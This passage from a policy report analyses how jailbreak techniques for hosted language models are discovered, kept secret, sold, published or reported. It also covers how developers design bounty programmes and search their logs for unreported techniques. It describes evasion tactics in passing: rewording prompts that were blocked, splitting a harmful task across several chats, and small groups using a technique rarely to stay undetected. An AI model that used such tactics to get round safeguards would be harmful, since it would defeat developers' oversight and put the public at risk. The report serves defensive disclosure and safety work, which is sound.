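Ablon and Bogart found much lower rediscovery rates. Outsiders had discovered and disclosed 5.76% of a stockpile after a year, and 0.87% after 90 days. Herr and colleagues considered these rates too low, since their three-month figures were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

Much of the gap comes from BUSBY picking flaws that would be useful in operations, which may be harder to find than the typical serious flaw that gets reported. Ablon and Bogart also measured from when a private group found a flaw, while Herr and colleagues measured from when someone first told the software maker. In the terms used for jailbreaks, Herr and colleagues were measuring what happens after the hidden period ends.

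Part of the disagreement also comes from how Ablon and Bogart summarised their data. Their 5.76% is the median of yearly figures that varied a lot. If outsiders expose flaws at a constant rate, an average secret life of 6.9 years implies that they expose about 13% each year, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues found. That 13% is based on a smaller set of exploits, from which Ablon and Bogart had removed those of uncertain status, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

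The dispute matters less to a developer with good monitoring. In the five-holder example, replacing the invented value of r with RAND's 5.76% a year gives a hidden period of 860 days, while the Android rate of 21.9% gives 596. If p is ten times higher, the figures are 177 and 162 days, so a developer that is good at spotting misuse doesn't need a precise estimate of rediscovery.

### Why jailbreaks probably die sooner

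Attackers run a software exploit against a victim's computer, so the software's vendor may never see it. In the model's terms, p is close to zero, and a group can use the exploit heavily without much risk that the vendor will notice. A jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers every time, so p is higher unless the developer keeps no logs.

Jailbreaks may also have shorter lives than software exploits for other reasons. Finding a serious software flaw usually takes specialist skill, while anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, so others may well rediscover a jailbreak sooner. Developers also replace models often, which may accidentally stop some techniques from working. ChatGPT is four years old, so no jailbreak for it could yet have lasted the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated for exploits.

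The patching period is harder to compare. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (Heng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traced 312 flaws related to the programming language Java. In 86% of cases, a fix was available before the flaw became public. When the announcement came first, the fix took another 10 days on average. These figures leave out the time between the vendor learning of a flaw and the announcement. Heng and colleagues infer that Apache knew about the 2021 flaw in Log4j, its widely used Java software, for two weeks before releasing a fix. That fix was incomplete, and Apache had to issue another within days.

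Developers could replace these borrowed figures with their own. After patching a technique, a developer can search its stored conversations for the earliest use and count the days until its staff noticed. The count will be too low if the technique was first used before the oldest logs, and an average across techniques will leave out those the developer hasn't found.

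## Why finders report, publish, sell or keep a technique

How long a technique stays hidden depends first on whether its finder reports it to the developer, publishes it, sells it or keeps it. Keeping it leaves the other options open, while publishing it destroys most of its resale value and may disqualify the finder from a bounty. Undecided finders therefore have a reason to wait, and some techniques probably stay private only because their finders haven't decided what to do with them.

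A finder who waits risks someone else reporting the technique first. At the invented rediscovery rate used earlier, 1/1,000 a day, the chance of that is about 9% within 90 days and about 31% within a year. The original finder would then lose the credit, any bounty and eventually the technique itself.

| Choice | Possible gains | What the finder gives up | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A fix, a bounty, professional credit | Use of the technique after the patch, sometimes the right to discuss it | No reply, admitting to a breach of the usage policy |
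| Publish | An audience, job offers, pressure on the developer | Most bounties, any sale | Account bans, other people doing harm with it |
| Sell | Money | Control over who uses it and how much | Lawsuits, prosecution, early exposure |
| Keep | Continued use | Money and public credit | Leaks, rediscovery, account bans |

People who talk openly about breaking models rarely put money first. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who attack language models by hand. Most did it in their own time, mainly out of curiosity, concern or a sense of fun. Attention and the prospect of a job mattered too. One participant's joke prompt reached about 100,000 people, and another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this". The study covered people who share their work openly, and the researchers acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to crimes. The interviews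 therefore explain why people report or publish techniques much better than why they sell or keep them.

### Reporting to the developer

Reporting suits a finder who wants the technique fixed and doesn't need it afterwards. Fear of causing harm leads people to report, especially when a technique gets a model to answer questions about weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a powerful technique isn't safe to post, because criminals could use it until the developer patches it. A finder who agrees but can't get the developer's attention may see silence as the only acceptable option.

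Money can also motivate finders to report. In August 2025 OpenAI ran a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in its gpt-oss models, according to Dataconomy (2025). But finders can't be sure a report will earn anything, and many programmes require them to sign an NDA.

Developers may also not act on a report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, Gleave has found that developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Independent finders have even less influence over what developers do.

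A finder who reports a technique admits to using it. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe-harbour promises may not clearly apply, because the usual security programmes often exclude jailbreaks. A finder who keeps quiet has broken the same rules but hasn't identified themselves to the developer.

### Publishing at once

A finder who publishes gets an audience immediately and doesn't need anyone's permission. In 2023, Albert's newsletter about prompts had several thousand readers, Metz reported, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's messages about jailbreaks. Finders faced little social pressure against publishing at the time. Only one participant in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* recalled being criticised for it, by somebody who felt that publicising jailbreaks was making them fashionable.

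Publishing has since become riskier for finders, who can now lose their accounts with the platform as well as with the developer. Besides the bans on Reddit and X, GitHub was removing repositories of jailbreak material, according to a December 2025 report by PiunikaWeb.

Finders who publish at once argue that doing so forces the developer to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some people publish for this reason, and others for attention or in retaliation after a company has treated them badly. Publication also informs people building products on a model. One interviewee worried about prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads hijack it. Nobody had a fix, so this person wanted builders to know that some applications were unsafe to build. Another wanted the public to see that safeguards fail against a clever opponent, regardless of what the head of OpenAI believed.

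Defenders learn from public techniques too. Professional testers at companies told the researchers that they had relied on Twitter to build their collections of attacks.

The main objection is that other people can use the technique before the patch arrives. The invented values from the earlier model give a sense of the scale:

| What happens | Users | Days until patched | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|
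| Five holders keep it secret | 5 | 530 | 26,500 |
| Someone publishes it | 5,000 | 31 | 1,550,000 |
| Someone reports it and the developer acts | 5 | 30 | 1,500 |

Publishing the technique multiplies its total use by about 58, even though it then works for a much shorter time. But publishing reduces criminal use if all five original holders are criminals and fewer than one in 58 of the public users are. Reporting the technique is better than publishing it or keeping it private, provided that the developer acts on the report.

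The case for publishing at once is strongest when dangerous people already have the technique and the developer has ignored a private report. Finders usually don't know whether dangerous people have it, but they can test whether the developer will respond by reporting it privately and setting a deadline. The 240-day-old prompt that Shen and colleagues tested suggests that publication doesn't guarantee a quick fix either.

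### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known advocate of immediate publication is a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator or Pliny the Prompter. Pliny posted a working jailbreak for GPT-4o four hours after OpenAI introduced the model in May 2024. Anyone could copy the prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched the jailbreak.

In an interview with VentureBeat that year, Pliny described a strong dislike of being told something is impossible. Pliny also wanted to show that content filters are fairly futile, and argued that removing them would be better for transparency and freedom of information. Pliny still earned money while publishing, through contract work that at the time included some testing of AI models. Developers had sent warnings but never banned Pliny's accounts.

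Pliny also said that no developer had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a few more attempts or a couple of changed words would revive prompts that people reported had stopped working. This is Pliny's own account, but it fits the finding by Shen and colleagues that small changes to wording restored many blocked prompts. It also suggests that publishing harms skilled finders less than beginners, because skilled finders can quickly replace a prompt that stops working, while a beginner who depends on a borrowed prompt is left without one.

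Pliny started a Discord server, BASI, with a handful of friends from Twitter who set each other challenges. It had 40,000 members by December 2025, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*. Members can't keep techniques shared on a server that size secret from developers, and Pliny's stated aim was to teach people.

The same commitment to openness has led Pliny to pass up money. Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic bounty after demanding that its data be made public. In August 2025, Pliny published a jailbreak for gpt-oss while OpenAI's $500,000 challenge was open. Dataconomy wrote that this would probably hurt Pliny's chances of a prize. A private report would have offered less protection than usual in that case because gpt-oss can be downloaded.

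In July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but, unusually, withheld it for a disclosure period, citing a fear of "more model bans". Pliny was probably referring to the US government's action against Fable 5 the month before. Pliny had always published on the assumption that the worst a developer would do was patch the prompt. If a government may respond by taking the model away, publishing can reduce the open access that Pliny wants. A finder can therefore start to favour coordinated disclosure without trusting developers any more than before.

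Outsiders cannot test the technique announced in July because it was withheld, and the announcement remains a claim unless a developer or independent tester confirms it. A recent dispute is a reason for caution. In June Pliny claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Both had an interest in their own account being believed. Announcing a technique without releasing it lets a finder take early credit and still decide later whether to report, publish, sell or keep it.

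### Keeping a secret within a group

Someone who keeps a technique for personal use has to trust only themselves. When a group shares a technique, each member gets the full benefit of their own use but suffers only part of the loss when it leaks.

The five holders in the earlier example each use a technique ten times a day and can expect it to stay hidden for another 500 days. If one of them posts it and the developer notices that day, each holder loses about 5,000 uses, or 25,000 for the group. A holder who values public recognition more than 5,000 uses will gain by posting, even if the recognition is worth far less than the group's loss.

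The problem is worse in larger groups, where each member has less reason to be careful although the group as a whole has more at stake. With 50 holders, the technique is expected to stay hidden for only another 91 days, so each member has about 910 uses to lose and the group has about 45,000. Heavy use creates the same problem because every extra request benefits one person but slightly raises the risk of discovery for everyone.

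Groups can respond by vetting new members, setting rules against sharing, or requiring newcomers to bring a technique of their own. A newcomer who brings one proves some skill and has something to lose if the group falls apart.

Only some of this is documented for jailbreak groups. The clearest evidence of a rule against sharing is still the "Anarchy" case, where the group relied on goodwill.

Some groups also vet their members, but the evidence doesn't show that they do it to protect secrets. Latent Space describes BT6, a group of 28 hackers led by Pliny and a colleague, which vets members for skill and integrity. BT6 says it favours radical transparency and turns down work if it can't publish the data. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* mentions an invitation-only Slack workspace for professional testers. Its members may just want to talk to colleagues from other companies.

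The idea that jailbreak groups trade one technique for another is an inference from software exploit circles, where the evidence is indirect. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) describes a Russian exploit market that admitted only people already active in related communities. Being active doesn't necessarily mean handing over an exploit, but both require newcomers to contribute before they can benefit. In the interviews with people who attack language models, one participant described a much looser exchange, in which perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter borrowed each other's ideas in group chats, as performers do in improvised comedy.

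Some holders of software exploits can also use the courts to keep them private. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reports that a judge ordered a researcher's published iPhone exploit taken offline in a lawsuit that accused the researcher of stealing valuable trade secrets. A company that holds jailbreaks might try the same approach, but a criminal group probably could not.

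### Selling access

The most detailed public account of a group selling access comes from Microsoft's legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia. Early in 2025 it named four of the alleged developers, who were from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group that used login credentials customers had accidentally exposed online to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. The group altered what the services could do, then resold access along with detailed instructions for producing forbidden material, much of it sexual images of celebrities.

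Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Selling through a provider lowers the creator's risk, because the provider deals with the buyers and is easier to catch. When the accounts are stolen, the legitimate customer gets the bill and any ban.

After Microsoft sued the group and a court let it seize a website the network depended on, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to implicate other people, and someone published the lawyers' personal details. Secrecy had benefited all the members until each faced personal legal trouble, when some could hope to gain by exposing the rest.

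Storm-2139 sold a package of a working account, a modified tool, instructions, and computing time that someone else had paid for, so the case can't show what a jailbreak is worth by itself. Microsoft mentions payment tiers but gives no prices.

Other prices provide only rough comparisons. Lin and colleagues cite Muah.AI, an application built on uncensored models that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. *Cream Skimming the Underground* gives prices for hacking tools and software exploits:

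| Market | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground forums | $1 | $100 | $4,400 |
| Russian market with vetted members | $100 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The researchers attribute the difference to vetting, because members of the closed market discussed more mature products. The forum prices also included some for website subscriptions, which tend to cost less than exploits. None of these figures is the price of a jailbreak technique.

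Finders can also lawfully take a technique to someone other than the developer. 0DIN, for example, accepts jailbreak submissions. It also offers a scanner that companies can use to check their own systems with more than 400 test attacks drawn from bug bounties and security research.

### Whether a black market competes with bounties

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. To estimate roughly how much a seller might earn, suppose customers pay $20 a month, use the service ten times a day and never see the technique. Suppose also that the chances of detection, leaks and rediscovery are the same as in the earlier example, and that the patch takes 30 days.

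| Customers | Expected life of the technique | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 506 days | $3,400 |
| 100 | 120 days | $8,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 days | $27,000 |

Revenue grows much more slowly than the number of customers, because more customers expose the technique sooner. Even with 1,000 customers, the seller earns slightly less than the $30,000 bounty that Pliny passed up, and that is before paying for the model or stealing access to it. The seller also risks prosecution. If the patch took 240 days, however, the same seller would earn about $167,000, so a developer that patches quickly makes selling less attractive, whatever bounty it offers.

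Uncensored models also hold down the price of jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues found 25 such models with more than a million downloads each. A criminal who wants a phishing email has little reason to pay for a jailbreak when a free model will write one. A buyer should pay only for what the hosted model does better than a free one while the technique is likely to keep working.

Some customers still pay for hosted models. The resold Grok service and Storm-2139 both operated while uncensored alternatives were available. The reason may be convenience, image quality or cheap computing on stolen accounts. These cases show a market for unrestricted access, but they do not show that criminals bid against developers for new techniques. Resellers who can combine public techniques may not need to buy new ones.

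Anthropic's argument is more plausible for a rare technique that unlocks something only the strongest hosted models can do. A buyer planning a serious attack might pay far more than a forum user, and governments have long bought software exploits. Such a technique has no public price, and the only direct testimony is weak. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that, as far as Pliny knew, no government agency or private contractor had tried to buy a jailbreak.

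Most finders, then, probably weigh a bounty against the pleasure of publishing a technique or the usefulness of keeping it, more than against what criminals would pay. A larger payment may persuade someone who wants to be paid for their time, but it would do little to persuade a finder like Pliny, who objected to the secrecy.

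## Setting up a reporting channel that finders will use

A finder who is willing to report a technique needs somewhere to send it. Most large AI developers run bug bounties, but these mainly cover ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their terms vary a lot:

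| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can take part | Top reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cybersecurity, on Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No, under an NDA |
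| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None, with possible exceptions | Anyone | Case by case | Not stated for jailbreaks |
| Google, Meta and xAI bounties | None | | | |

### Which harms to cover

A narrow scope makes reports easier to judge. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers only universal jailbreaks that get detailed information about biological threats past the company's classifiers. A technique has to get answers to a set of harmful biology questions that Anthropic gives participants. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, required one prompt that would get answers to all five of OpenAI's questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A fixed list of questions gives everyone the same target and avoids arguments over what counts as universal.

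The drawback is that finders may have tried their technique on a different subject. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak while asking about hacking has no biology results to submit, and developers shouldn't want strangers asking about pathogens just to qualify. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies.

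In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for AI safety problems but excluded jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix.

Google's exclusion seems to depend partly on who gets hurt. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover attacks that change a victim's account, but not forbidden content that users generate in their own sessions. This distinction makes sense for an offensive joke, which may reach only the person who asked for it, but less sense for weapon instructions, because the victims are outside the conversation.

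Google had already paid more than $430,000 for other flaws in its AI products when it launched a dedicated AI bounty, but it kept the exclusion, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google considers a bounty the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort, a claim that Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Even if Google is right, that is only a reason not to pay for each jailbreak as a separate bug, and its staff would still benefit from hearing about the technique.

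TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes that Google asks for jailbreak reports through the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. They could also fill in a legal form, but Google warns that it may not act on it. Neither option let them describe the jailbreak that produced the response, so Google's staff would have to work it out themselves.

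Meta limits its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Meta still excluded jailbreaks a year later. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, accepts reports of security flaws through HackerOne and directs jailbreak reports to an email address.

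A developer could take every jailbreak report through one form, have staff send each to the right team, and reward only the serious ones. Anthropic instead leaves finders to choose among the biology bounty, a public form, the cyber channel and email. Its general disclosure policy and the rules of its security bounty also give different email addresses for jailbreaks.

### Open to everyone or by invitation

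Vetting people before asking them to extract information about biological weapons helps keep the test questions away from malicious people and lets staff tell authorised testing from misuse. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to its most advanced model with the current classifiers, for authorised testing only. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience.

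Invitation-only programmes poorly suit someone who already has a technique. That person must apply, wait and sign a contract before submitting anything. A hobbyist may have no affiliation to put on the form, and a pseudonymous finder like Pliny may not want to give their real name.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside these programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page in January 2026 offered everyone a form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks. But the page mentioned no reward, reply time or protection for finders, so it only gave them somewhere to send a report.

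Open channels also attract bad reports, which language models have made very easy to write. GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

A flood of bad reports makes genuine finders wait longer. Suppose a developer's staff can check 20 reports a week. If ten genuine reports arrive with ten bad ones, the staff finish in a week. If the same ten arrive with 390 bad ones, the staff need 20 weeks, and a genuine report waits about ten weeks on average.

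In its security bounty, Anthropic requires a working demonstration and reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports that come from scanners or AI. Rejecting everything written by AI would be a mistake, since a finder who writes poor English may ask a model to describe a genuine technique. Jailbreaks are fairly easy to screen automatically, because a developer can test a submitted prompt on a fixed list of questions before anyone reads the report. Automatic screening would miss techniques that need a long conversation or a skilled user, so staff should check some of the reports that fail it by hand.

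A sensible combination is to take reports from anyone but give test questions and special access only to people the developer has vetted.

### Paid or unpaid

Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 when it expanded its invitation-only bounty, then up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased system, and its limit was $35,000 by May 2026. OpenAI raised its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. These increases suggest that both companies value the reports, but they don't show how many extra techniques the money brought in.

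OpenAI's much larger increase in November 2026 was for security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rewards for vulnerabilities in the company's software and doesn't mention jailbreaks. The $50,000 reward for a universal biology jailbreak is less than a third of the new maximum for a software flaw.

Some of the new terms of OpenAI's security bounty would also suit a jailbreak bounty. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers develop a fix. It applies the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward, and tops up bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. Without a rule like this, someone holding a jailbreak who expects rewards to rise has a reason to delay reporting it.

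Payment also encourages people to submit anything that might earn money, and it creates disputes over who was first. OpenAI offered the full GPT-5.5 reward only to the first person whose prompt cleared all five questions, though it allowed for smaller awards. This rule gives finders a reason to hurry, but the second person to find a technique may get nothing. A small payment for duplicates would be worthwhile, because a duplicate shows that other people can find the technique.

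Anthropic pays nothing for reports to its cyber channel. Since people who openly break models rarely put money first, some will probably report for free if they can publish afterwards. Professional testers may be less willing to give away work they normally sell.

### NDA or embargo

An NDA can let the developer decide whether a finder ever describes a technique. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or any details of the questions, models and classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms put all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under an NDA.

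Some lasting secrecy makes sense for biology. The outputs may be dangerous long after the jailbreak is patched, and anyone with the question list could tailor a prompt to it. Jailbreak patches are also rarely complete, so publishing a method just after the patch may help someone else find a variant.

An embargo requires secrecy only for a limited time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers in software security traditionally kept quiet for a few months, but could privately warn other affected parties, while the company fixed a flaw. They argue that the current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

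The NDAs also leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. For software flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report separately to every affected company, and Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports. Its cyber channel similarly lets finders tell other developers about the same jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber channel is more open because Anthropic was under outside pressure to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks after the US government acted against Fable 5. The timing supports this, but cybersecurity and biology also differ. Security researchers have decades of experience in publishing flaws, and defenders can often patch their systems after a leak, while no comparable fix exists for a leaked pathogen recipe.

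An embargo without an end date can work much like an NDA. In its security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation first. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Finders should check whether an embargo has an end date.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. This would keep most of the NDA's protection while giving finders something to show an employer.

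### What an NDA costs in reports

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer offers a $25,000 bounty and a finder expects a 30% chance that the developer will accept the report and pay. Reporting is then worth $7,500 to the finder on average. If the finder instead used the technique for a while and then published it, they would gain $3,000 from using it and $5,000 in reputation and future work, or $8,000 in total.

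| Offer | Expected bounty | Lost use | Lost publication | Net value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 with an NDA | $7,500 | $3,000 | $5,000 | –$500 |
| $25,000 without an NDA | $7,500 | $3,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
| $41,700 with an NDA | $12,500 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| $25,000 with an NDA and a 50% chance of payment | $12,500 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Unpaid, without an NDA | $0 | $3,000 | $0 | –$3,000 |

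Dropping the NDA would turn this finder's expected $500 loss from reporting into a $4,500 gain. To achieve the same result with the NDA in place, the developer would have to raise the bounty to about $41,700, or keep it at $25,000 and raise the finder's chance of payment to 50%, perhaps by accepting more kinds of jailbreak.

The calculation assumes that publishing after a fix is worth as much as publishing immediately. A patched technique may attract less attention than a working one, so the real gain from dropping the NDA would be somewhat smaller.

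The unpaid channel is the worst option for this finder, but it is better than the $25,000 bounty with an NDA for anyone who values publication at more than $7,500. A finder who values publication at $20,000 would need a bounty of about $76,700 to break even under an NDA. Someone with no interest in publishing loses nothing by signing. To attract both kinds of finder, a developer could offer a choice between a larger reward with an NDA and a smaller one with an embargo.

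### Safe harbour

In its disclosure policy of February 2025 and its security bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its security rules. It excludes jailbreaks from the scope of both but invites people to report them by email. A finder who does so can't tell whether the promise applies. The promise also doesn't mention account bans, which probably worry most finders more than lawsuits do.

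Under its 2024 rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI directed reports about model behaviour to a separate form and generally didn't pay for them, but it explicitly extended its safe harbour to the research behind them. A developer can therefore protect people who report jailbreaks without paying them.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors from law, security, machine learning and other fields. They warn that companies' terms of service can deter research by banning reverse engineering or automated data collection. They want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke the published rules. Anthropic, by contrast, reserves the right to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith.

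The main objection to a broad safe harbour is that criminals could claim to be researchers when the developer catches them. Developers can reduce this risk by setting conditions that genuine researchers can meet, such as stopping once they have shown that a technique works and reporting it within a few weeks. But a strict deadline would discourage anyone who has held a technique for a year from reporting it. To learn about old techniques, developers could occasionally offer an amnesty to holders who haven't used them to cause harm.

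### Who grades the reports

Anthropic grades reports to its biology bounty at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and pays on a sliding scale. Grading internally makes sense because the staff know what their safeguards should block, and readers might learn from a very detailed public rubric which biological information matters most.

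Developers have an interest in giving jailbreaks low grades. A low grade saves a company money and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, spares it from having to admit, after boasting about its safeguards, that someone found a universal jailbreak. Different companies may also grade the same jailbreak very differently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric that an expert in the field could apply, and ideally to let finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include these cases in published statistics. That is a modest request, since the developer would keep the final say. Independent experts would cost money and need access to dangerous material, so it would make sense to limit appeals to the most serious reports.

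Developers should be careful about basing rewards on a scale designed for something else. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a technique scores lower on one measure if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for estimating risk, but a developer that based bounties on the total score could pay a discreet finder less than a careless one.

### How quickly to answer

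xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report. One case isn't enough to tell how xAI treats other reports, but finders who hear about it may reasonably expect the same response.

Leaving reports unanswered makes every other part of a programme less attractive to finders. If the developer in the invented example left half of its reports unread, the finder's chance of payment would fall from 30% to 15%. Reporting would then be worth only $750 on average, even without an NDA.

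Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain some of the silence. If staff acknowledge a report and the technique later causes harm, victims could use the acknowledgment to show the company knew about the danger. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting risks because a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away from the bill.

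This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that any company has ignored a report because of it. Understaffing would explain ignored reports equally well. Ignoring a report also seems a poor legal defence, because the finder keeps a copy and the automated reply is evidence that the company received it.

Some delays happen because jailbreaks are hard to reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a model may respond differently to the same input. When a reported problem doesn't appear, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the problem is rare. If it occurs in 1% of attempts, they would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

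The standard flaw report that Longpre and Appel propose would help staff check finders' claims. Finders would say which system they used and when, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. They would also add tags to help staff set priorities and, for harmful outputs, state how often the problem appears. If a finder reports that a technique worked in 12 of 200 attempts, staff know that about 50 attempts should be enough to reproduce it.

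Longpre and Appel also want finders to be able to report anonymously and stay in touch with the staff who are reproducing and fixing the flaw. They point out that an ordinary company email address doesn't support this.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days. Developers could make the same promise for jailbreaks, then tell the finder when staff have reproduced the technique and when they have patched it. A finder who knows that staff are working on a report has less reason to publish out of frustration.

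### Permanent or for a few weeks

Short programmes are easier to staff and budget for, and they suit a developer that wants to test a new safeguard before launch. But finders discover techniques all year. OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5 biology bounty from 25 August to 15 September 2025, so someone who found a technique that October was too late to apply.

OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent in July 2026, and Anthropic also reviews applications throughout the year. Even a permanent programme may cover only some models. OpenAI ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope, with later models to be added. A technique that works only on an older model may earn its finder nothing, even if customers still use that model. Developers can keep a basic channel open for every model they host and use contests or paid testing when they want extra attention on a new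 one.

### Whether good finders are staying away

The number of reports is a poor measure of a channel's success, because bad reports can raise it even as skilled finders leave. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on the technology forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, most of them critical. Commenters complained that the NDA would silence participants and that people whose reports OpenAI rejected would have no recourse. One was interested in the work but thought signing an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments suggest some capable people stay away, but people with complaints are more likely to comment.

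Developers can better judge whether the channel works by recording how they first learned of each technique they patch. If serious techniques keep turning up in public posts or conversation logs before anyone reports them, the channel isn't reaching people it should. Staff can ask the finders who posted publicly why they didn't report.

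## Finding techniques that nobody reports

Some people will never report a technique, whatever terms the developer offers. The developer can still look for it in its own logs and in the communities where people share jailbreaks. It can also pay experts to find it independently, run a public contest or have software search for it. A developer that relies on only one of these methods will miss techniques that another would have found.

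### Searching the logs

A developer's logs usually contain every use of a secret technique, but these uses are hard to recognise. The live safeguards have already missed them and will usually miss them again when run on the logs.

Staff therefore need other signals. An account might get a long run of refusals and then none, or several accounts might paste the same passage in front of unrelated questions. Developers can also run checks on stored conversations that take more time and computing power, because no user is waiting for an answer. OpenAI uses this kind of offline detection alongside its live classifiers. For GPT-6 Astra, it also made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations, which should help against people who split a harmful task across several chats.

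*JailbreaksOverTime* describes a way to spot techniques unlike any the developer has seen. It starts with conversations in which an automatic filter judged the model's answer harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question that came with it, and the system tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

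At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It also caught some machine-generated attacks that a detector trained on earlier jailbreaks had missed.

A 1% false positive rate is still high for a large service. Suppose a developer screens a million conversations a day, 100 of which use the same secret technique. The system would flag about 96 of those, along with roughly 10,000 harmless conversations. Staff could then group the flagged prompts by similar wording, since 96 uses of one technique should stand out from 10,000 unrelated mistakes.

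The method works worst against small, careful groups. It depends on a filter noticing harmful answers, and a filter that looks for violence or hate may miss calmly written laboratory instructions. The researchers accept some misses because a widely used technique should trigger the filter before long, but five people who rarely use a technique may never trigger it.

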